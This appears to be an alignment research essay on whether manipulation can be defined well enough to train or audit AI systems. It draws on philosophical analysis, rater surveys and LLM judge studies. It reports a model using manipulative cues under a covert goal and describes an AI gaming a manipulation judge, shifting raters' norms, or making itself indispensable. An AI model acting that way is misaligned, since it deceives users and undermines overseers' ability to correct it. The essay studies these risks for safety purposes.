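Today's language models seem able to recognize and discuss manipulation fairly well, though this may not solve most of the problem. They are trained on many novels, therapy manuals and philosophy papers, and can discuss a guilt trip about as sensibly as most people. DeepMind's judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases. Gemini used far more manipulative cues when the researchers told it to, which would be hard to do without some grasp of what they are. Christiano's 2017 hope that an AI could easily predict when an overseer would object looks more realistic now than it did then.

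Plain instructions can also work without a formal definition. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its average score for encouraging dependency fell by 1.41 points out of 10, and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03. If developers only want to stop an ordinary chatbot from putting obvious pressure on users, a good model with clear instructions may be enough.

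A model may understand a concept and still not be guided by it. Gemini, when given only a covert goal and told not to deceive anyone, still used one of the cues in about one in eleven responses. It may not have recognised what it was doing, or it may have recognised it and given the goal more weight. A better grasp of the concept would help only in the first case.

A learned judge is also a proxy, so its mistakes become more dangerous once a developer rewards an AI for a low manipulation score. Because the judge does poorly on hard cases, the AI has many ways to influence people without raising its score. If the developer also kept a separate judge for audits and never used it in training, they could at least notice when the two judges' scores diverged.

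### When the AI changes the judges

Even a judge that matched human opinions perfectly would be vulnerable, because the AI can influence those opinions. If the AI gradually shifted social norms in its favour, as Byrnes fears, a concept learned from human judgment would change with them.

Suppose a developer blocks any tactic that most raters consider manipulative, and collects fresh ratings every year. At first, 60% of raters object to an AI that flatters people to win their agreement. But the raters use the AI themselves, and each year its friendly manner persuades another 3% of raters that flattery is just part of being friendly. After four years only 48% object, so the developer's system starts to allow it. The ratings still accurately reflect what people think, and each year's change looks like an ordinary shift in manners.

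The developer could prevent this by keeping the original ratings permanently. But moral opinions sometimes improve, and people might come to recognise a form of manipulation that the first raters had accepted. The original ratings also wouldn't cover tactics that no one had thought of at the time. Using a person's initial values as a baseline raised the same difficulty, but here it affects the definition itself.

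A partial remedy would be to collect ratings from people who have had little contact with the AI, and to investigate whenever their judgments differ from everyone else's. Such people will become harder to find as more people use AI, and they will still read and talk to those who do. The ratings alone also wouldn't show which group was right, because regular users might have lost their resistance to flattery or might have learned from experience that it does no harm.

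## What would conceptual analysis have to deliver to be useful for alignment?

Raters who disagree about flattery need a way to find out what they disagree about, and philosophers usually do this through conceptual analysis. They have applied it to manipulation for only about fifty years. They have worked much harder on analyzing knowledge, so the history of that work is a better guide to what the method can produce.

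### The attempt to define knowledge

Someone who guesses that a coin will land tails, and turns out to be right, didn't know that it would. Knowledge therefore seems to require a good basis as well as a true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the resulting definition. A person knows something if and only if:

1. it is true,
2. she believes it, and
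3. she is justified in believing it.

Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a simpler one in about 770. Thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water and walk towards it, but when they arrive they find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water ahead was true and reasonable, but they were right only by luck.

Philosophers spent decades trying to repair the definition. One repair adds that the belief must not be inferred from anything false, which deals with Gettier's own cases. But suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot copy, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. His belief is true by luck, even though he formed it just by looking and did not infer it from anything false.

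Robert Nozick required that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false, a condition called sensitivity. This excludes the travellers, who would have believed there was water even if there had been none. Saul Kripke tested this condition on the case of Henry, who drives through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. If the fakes are always green and real barns are always red, Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn is not. Sensitivity could therefore allow him to know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn.

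In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general recipe for counterexamples to definitions of knowledge as justified true belief plus an extra condition. If the condition doesn't guarantee truth, a justified belief can meet it and still be false. The recipe starts with such a belief and changes the case so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary has good eyesight and sees a man in her living room. She takes him for her husband, but he is her husband's brother. If her husband is also in the room, where she hasn't noticed him, her belief that he is there is true and her eyes are working just as well, but she still doesn't know that he is there.

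A similar recipe produces counterexamples to definitions of acceptable influence. It pairs an honest informer with a schemer who shares the same facts, as in Krueger's slot-machine example. A definition can avoid these counterexamples by referring to the schemer's purpose, just as a definition of knowledge can avoid Zagzebski's by ruling out luck. But it then has to say which purposes it rules out, and philosophers have had trouble saying which kinds of luck are incompatible with knowledge. For example, someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it was lucky to get the book, but still knows what she learned from it.

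### Has the method failed?

When Krueger proposed using conceptual analysis for alignment, one reader replied with a link to a blog post that called conceptual analysis a complete failure. Michael Huemer (2015) argues the same from the historical record in *The Failure of Analysis and the Nature of Concepts*. Socrates asked people what virtue, justice and knowledge were, and never found out. In the twentieth century many very able philosophers spent their careers on such questions, and Huemer thinks they produced only negative results. The modern search for a strict definition of knowledge also began earlier than most philosophers assume. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) traces it to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s, before Gettier.

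*Conceptual Engineering*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that people form concepts by bundling features that often occur together, then stretch the bundle as they apply a word to new things. If so, we have no reason to expect a short list of conditions to fit every use of a word.

One reply is that Huemer's standard is too strict. McGinn, in *Footnote to "Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?"*, argues that Gettier refuted one demanding idea of what an analysis must be, but that weaker kinds of analysis survive. Most philosophers still accept that knowledge requires truth and belief, even though they can't complete the list of requirements.

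The failed repairs also produced distinctions that a developer could use. Sensitivity, for example, may be a poor condition for knowledge, but it is a good test of an AI adviser. An adviser that calls a plan safe meets the condition if it would not have said so had the plan been unsafe. Developers could check this by planting a fault in a test plan and seeing whether the AI's answer changes. An AI that calls every plan safe would fail, even on plans that really are safe. But distinctions like this fall short of the coherent core that Krueger hoped to build algorithms around.

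### Capturing one strand of a word

The philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio came to doubt that a definition should try to fit every use. He had defined manipulation as intentional, covertly non-cooperative influence, in which manipulators pretend to cooperate with someone while pursuing their own ends at her expense. In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, he reports that some audience members called this definition "obviously wrong" or "ridiculous", and that each critic preferred a different one. Some objected that manipulation needn't be intentional, others that it needn't deceive anyone. He estimates that philosophers had already proposed about 20 definitions, and he expected that any change he made to satisfy one critic would provoke another.

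D'Ambrosio concluded that "manipulation" covers a "cloud" of related concepts, which classify ordinary cases the same way but differ on borderline ones. Suppose people disagree only about whether manipulation must be intentional, whether it must deceive, and whether it must be against the victim's interests. The possible answers give eight definitions. Iago is a manipulator under all eight, but a mother who openly makes her daughter feel guilty, for the daughter's own good, is a manipulator under only two.

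An opponent could say that one of the eight definitions is correct and philosophers haven't yet worked out which. D'Ambrosio answers that if competent speakers already knew the right definition implicitly, they ought to disagree less. Pointing to a clear case doesn't identify the right definition either, because every definition in the cloud includes the clear cases.

His own definition captures one sense of the word, and he thinks it is useful because it connects manipulation to an established theory of cooperative conversation. It would also help catch an AI that poses as a neutral adviser while working for a seller. It isn't meant to cover open nagging, and he could fairly say that anyone who objects to that omission is using a different concept, but a developer would still need a separate rule about nagging.

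D'Ambrosio also warns of merely verbal agreement, as when people agree that we must "save democracy" but mean different things by "democracy". Two AI companies that both promise not to manipulate anyone may likewise have promised different things.

### Definitions made for a purpose

If several definitions are legitimate, developers need some way to choose. Rudolf Carnap called a definition made for a theoretical purpose an explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four criteria for a good one:

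- *Similarity.* It applies in most of the cases where people used the old concept.
- *Exactness.* It has explicit rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness.* It supports many general statements.
- *Simplicity.* It is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example was "fish". Zoologists replaced the everyday idea of an animal that lives in water with a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could say much more about the narrower group. They changed the concept deliberately, so a whale is not a counterexample to their definition.

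By Carnap's standards, Cohen's ten features of manipulation do well on similarity and badly on exactness, while DeepMind's count of eight cues is more exact but less similar to the ordinary concept. Carnap's list includes nothing like the optimisation test because his kind of example doesn't need it. Temperature, for instance, is a successful explication of "warm", and a gas isn't being optimised to make a thermometer read low.

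P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one can amount to changing the subject. His objection would apply to a company that defined manipulation as only lying about prices and then reported that its chatbot never manipulates anyone.

Conceptual engineering, which the philosopher David Chalmers describes as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts, is a more recent and broader version of Carnap's project. *Conceptual Engineering* criticises Chalmers for deriving this description from definitions of "engineering", when an engineer would start with a problem. One of the essay's examples is the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. The everyday concept of sound combines a wave in the air with an experience of hearing. Once people separate the two, the question has an easy answer for each.

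How manipulation is defined affects what designers build. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that a designer who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence might add a disclaimer, which would do nothing about a subscription that is exhausting to cancel. He also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden, because this encourages people to tell potential victims to be more alert when they should be regulating the manipulators. Klenk leaves open how far these practical and moral reasons should outweigh accuracy.

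Some definitions of this kind already exist. According to Klenk, Kenton and colleagues, writing about language models in 2021, counted bypassing reason, trickery and pressure all as manipulation, arguing that a wider definition makes for a safer design, though they acknowledged that theirs might be too wide. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024), written for a legal purpose, separates two questions that the ordinary word combines: whether a practice is manipulation, which is a yes-or-no matter, and how manipulative it is, which depends on how likely it is to exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making. A regulator could use the degree of manipulation to decide which practices to investigate first.

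### Defining several terms together

Manipulation, consent and autonomy tend to appear in one another's definitions. Manipulation undermines autonomy, a choice is autonomous only if nobody manipulated the person into it, and consent has to be an autonomous choice. Defining them one at a time is therefore circular.

David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey, showed how to define such terms together. The method resembles solving simultaneous equations. Both $x+y=10$ and $x-y=4$ mention two unknowns, but only $x=7$ and $y=3$ satisfy both. For concepts, we write down what people take for granted about all three terms as one long statement $T$, and replace the terms with variables. The definition is then

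$$(\text{manipulation},\ \text{consent},\ \text{autonomy})=\text{the only }(m,c,a)\text{ for which }T(m,c,a)\text{ is true}.$$

A very short version of $T$ might contain four claims:

1. An influence on a choice is manipulation exactly when it stops the choice from being autonomous.
2. An agreement is consent exactly when it is an autonomous choice.
3. An agreement is not consent if the person agreed because of a lie.
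4. An agreement is consent if the person agreed because of a true and complete answer to her question.

A patient might agree to an operation because of a lie, a full answer to her question, or guilt her doctor made her feel. The first two claims don't settle whether any of these influences is manipulation. We could classify each one either way and adjust "consent" and "autonomy" to match, which gives eight consistent interpretations. The third claim settles the case of the lie and the fourth settles the case of the full answer, which leaves two interpretations that differ on whether making her feel guilty is manipulation.

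All the progress came from claims that use words from outside the circle, such as "lie" and "true". A longer $T$ would need many more claims of this kind, and people would have to agree on them. Until they do, a cautious developer could forbid whatever counts as manipulation under any remaining interpretation. Here, that would include the doctor's use of guilt.

Lewis also allowed that if nothing satisfies every claim, the terms can refer to whatever comes closest to satisfying them. So a false belief in an uncaused will, of the kind Byrnes describes, wouldn't by itself make "manipulation" meaningless. But someone would have to decide which of people's other beliefs about manipulation matter most, and an AI's view of what comes closest might differ from ours.

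### Do ordinary judgments agree?

All these methods rely on people's judgments about cases, so it matters whether those judgments agree. Two surveys suggest that they do. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* asked 961 people of 46 nationalities to describe a time when they suspected someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing was the most common setting, with 45% of the examples. Most of the participants' ratings, including those of how free and aware they had been, did not reliably depend on where they lived or on their age, politics or religion. According to the paper, this suggests "near universally shared beliefs" about unconscious manipulation.

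*Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three studies, with 222, 377 and 283 participants, and finds "remarkable agreement" between different kinds of people. But the answers depended on how the question was framed. People asked about manipulation in general suspected it most in research and therapy, while those asked about their own experience named media and marketing.

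This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half the people of each nationality called nagging manipulative, the nationalities would agree perfectly, but two people chosen at random would disagree half the time. Both surveys also covered only influence that people aren't aware of, so they can't show whether people think manipulation has to be hidden.

Studies in which people rate the same material show less agreement. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, participants rated how manipulative statements were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three sets of items written to be manipulative averaged between 4.5 and 4.7, and comparable neutral items, such as "Economists explain how recessions occur", averaged between 3.6 and 3.8, so on average people could only just tell the two kinds apart. Raters in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) read whole conversations with an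 AI and almost perfectly separated those in which the AI was meant to manipulate from the others. But they agreed exactly on the score, from 1 to 5, for only 6 of 17 conversations, and their alpha of 0.61 was a little below Krippendorff's minimum.

People therefore seem to share a rough idea of manipulation but disagree about its boundaries. Philosophers' judgments may not be a better guide. Klenk notes that these judgments may reflect the intuitions of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. But surveys could mislead if manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to apply.

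### What Krueger proposed and what remains

*Conceptual Analysis for AI Alignment* sets out a project in three stages, each of which should lead to at least one publication:

1. List the concepts relevant to safety, explain how they are related, and show how some combination of them could support the argument from corrigibility. Besides corrigibility itself, Krueger suggested reduced impact and interpretability.
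2. Study what philosophers have written about each concept and summarise it for safety researchers.
3. Try to turn the results into technical papers on safety or machine learning.

Krueger thought that at least one person should work full time on the philosophical literature. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the 2023 survey he wrote with Carroll and others, is a partial test of the second stage. Its four axes show which questions a definition has to answer, but the survey didn't find a coherent core. It is a limited test of the whole project because it covered only one concept, and his argument depends on several working together.

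Researchers have since done some of the third stage. For example, Ward and colleagues have formally defined intention. But nobody has combined the axes into a definition that a developer could use. The first stage is also unfinished, since researchers have not agreed on which concepts corrigibility requires.

Progress may have been slow partly because this work was hard to publish. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) observed that machine-learning conferences almost never accepted conceptual work, and that applied research had far more people and prestige. The essay also warns against treating mathematics as the goal, since "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". By that standard, the 2023 survey succeeded. Developers eventually need something they can train or test a system on, but formalizing a concept too early may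 only make confusion about it look rigorous.

### Letting AI extend the concept

In the projects so far, people do the analysis. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems will have to do some of it themselves. When philosophers test a definition on strange cases, they work out how to extend a concept beyond the cases it came from. An AI has to do the same whenever it meets a situation unlike those in its training.

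There may be no objectively correct way to extend people's concepts. Carlsmith's example is whether existing moral practice permits medical experiments on pigs. Different ways of refining the same values could give different answers, and people may still care that an AI extends their concepts in their way. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", extending concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. Teaching this might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. Carlsmith leaves open which people the AI should follow.

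Carlsmith thinks an AI's concepts can be imperfect as long as they withstand the optimisation the AI will actually apply. This is an easier standard than Wentworth's True Names. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour puts less strain on the concept than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Many mistakes are harmless, and recognising the most dangerous acts, such as killing everyone, doesn't take subtle philosophy. Hard questions can often wait until trustworthy AI systems can help with them.

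He thinks manipulation is an exception because the AI systems that help with those questions will probably be able to manipulate the people they help. If avoiding this requires a very human-like concept of manipulation, developers need that concept before they can safely rely on the systems' help. This is a strong reason to work on manipulation before most other moral concepts.

Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. He adds that when it becomes capable also matters, because developers want help with safety from earlier systems. There is little direct evidence about this. The closest test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), covers a related skill, judging proposals for safety experiments. It asked AI models which of two proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model,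 Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models scored too close to 50% to be clearly better than chance.

Philosophy may be even harder to judge, since a definition of manipulation doesn't eventually produce a result the way an experiment does. But the test involved few pairs, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. One reader of *TASTE* also doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

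Baig and colleagues' method of collecting human judgments may be more useful here than the models' scores. Four researchers rated each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. Agreement was measured between researchers in different pairs, so they couldn't raise it just by persuading their own partner. It rose from 53% before the discussion to 68% for the revised ratings that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were substantive, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

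### Four requirements

A useful analysis of manipulation would first need to specify what the definition is for. If the purpose is to keep overseers able to correct an AI, the definition should cover an AI that makes itself indispensable to a hospital, whether or not people would ordinarily call that manipulation. Many false alarms would also be acceptable, because an overseer can ask someone else for the same information. A definition for comparing shopping assistants would have to meet different requirements.

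Second, it would need to deliver *a bank of agreed cases*. The list of tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation would be a good start. According to the entry, making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral, so the bank should include pairs of cases that differ in one such detail. Each case should also record what the speaker knew, wanted and left out, because a transcript alone isn't enough. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation.

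Raters could judge the cases by the method used for *TASTE*. The cases they still disagree about should go into a separate file, because discarding them would make the set easier than real life. Whoever writes the definition shouldn't see all the cases, so that some remain for testing it.

Third, developers would need *an adversarial search for counterexamples*. They could pay people and train AI systems to find influence that the definition permits but informed raters reject, and harmless influence that it forbids. The raters should see the influencer's plan, or a good manipulator might persuade them too. If 300 independent attempts all fail, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. But this estimate wouldn't apply to a cleverer attacker, so they would have to repeat the search for each more capable model.

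Finally, they would need *a rule for what to do with the results*. Krueger suggested that a serious attempt at analysis could help people decide whether to formalise a concept or have a machine learn it, but he gave no rule for deciding. A simple one might be:

| What the developers find | What they do |
|---|---|
| A short definition matches the bank and survives the search, and they can measure its terms | Formalise the concept |
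| Raters disagree, but each group judges consistently by its own standard | Split it and write a rule for each standard that matters |
| Raters agree about new cases, but no short definition predicts their judgments | Train a model on the judgments, and keep a separate one for audits |
| Raters still disagree without any pattern, or change their minds when someone rewords the same case | Drop it and use narrower concepts, such as lying or hiding a conflict of interest |

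Developers should decide how much agreement is enough before they see the results. Otherwise, a company with a product ready for release could decide that the disputed cases didn't matter.
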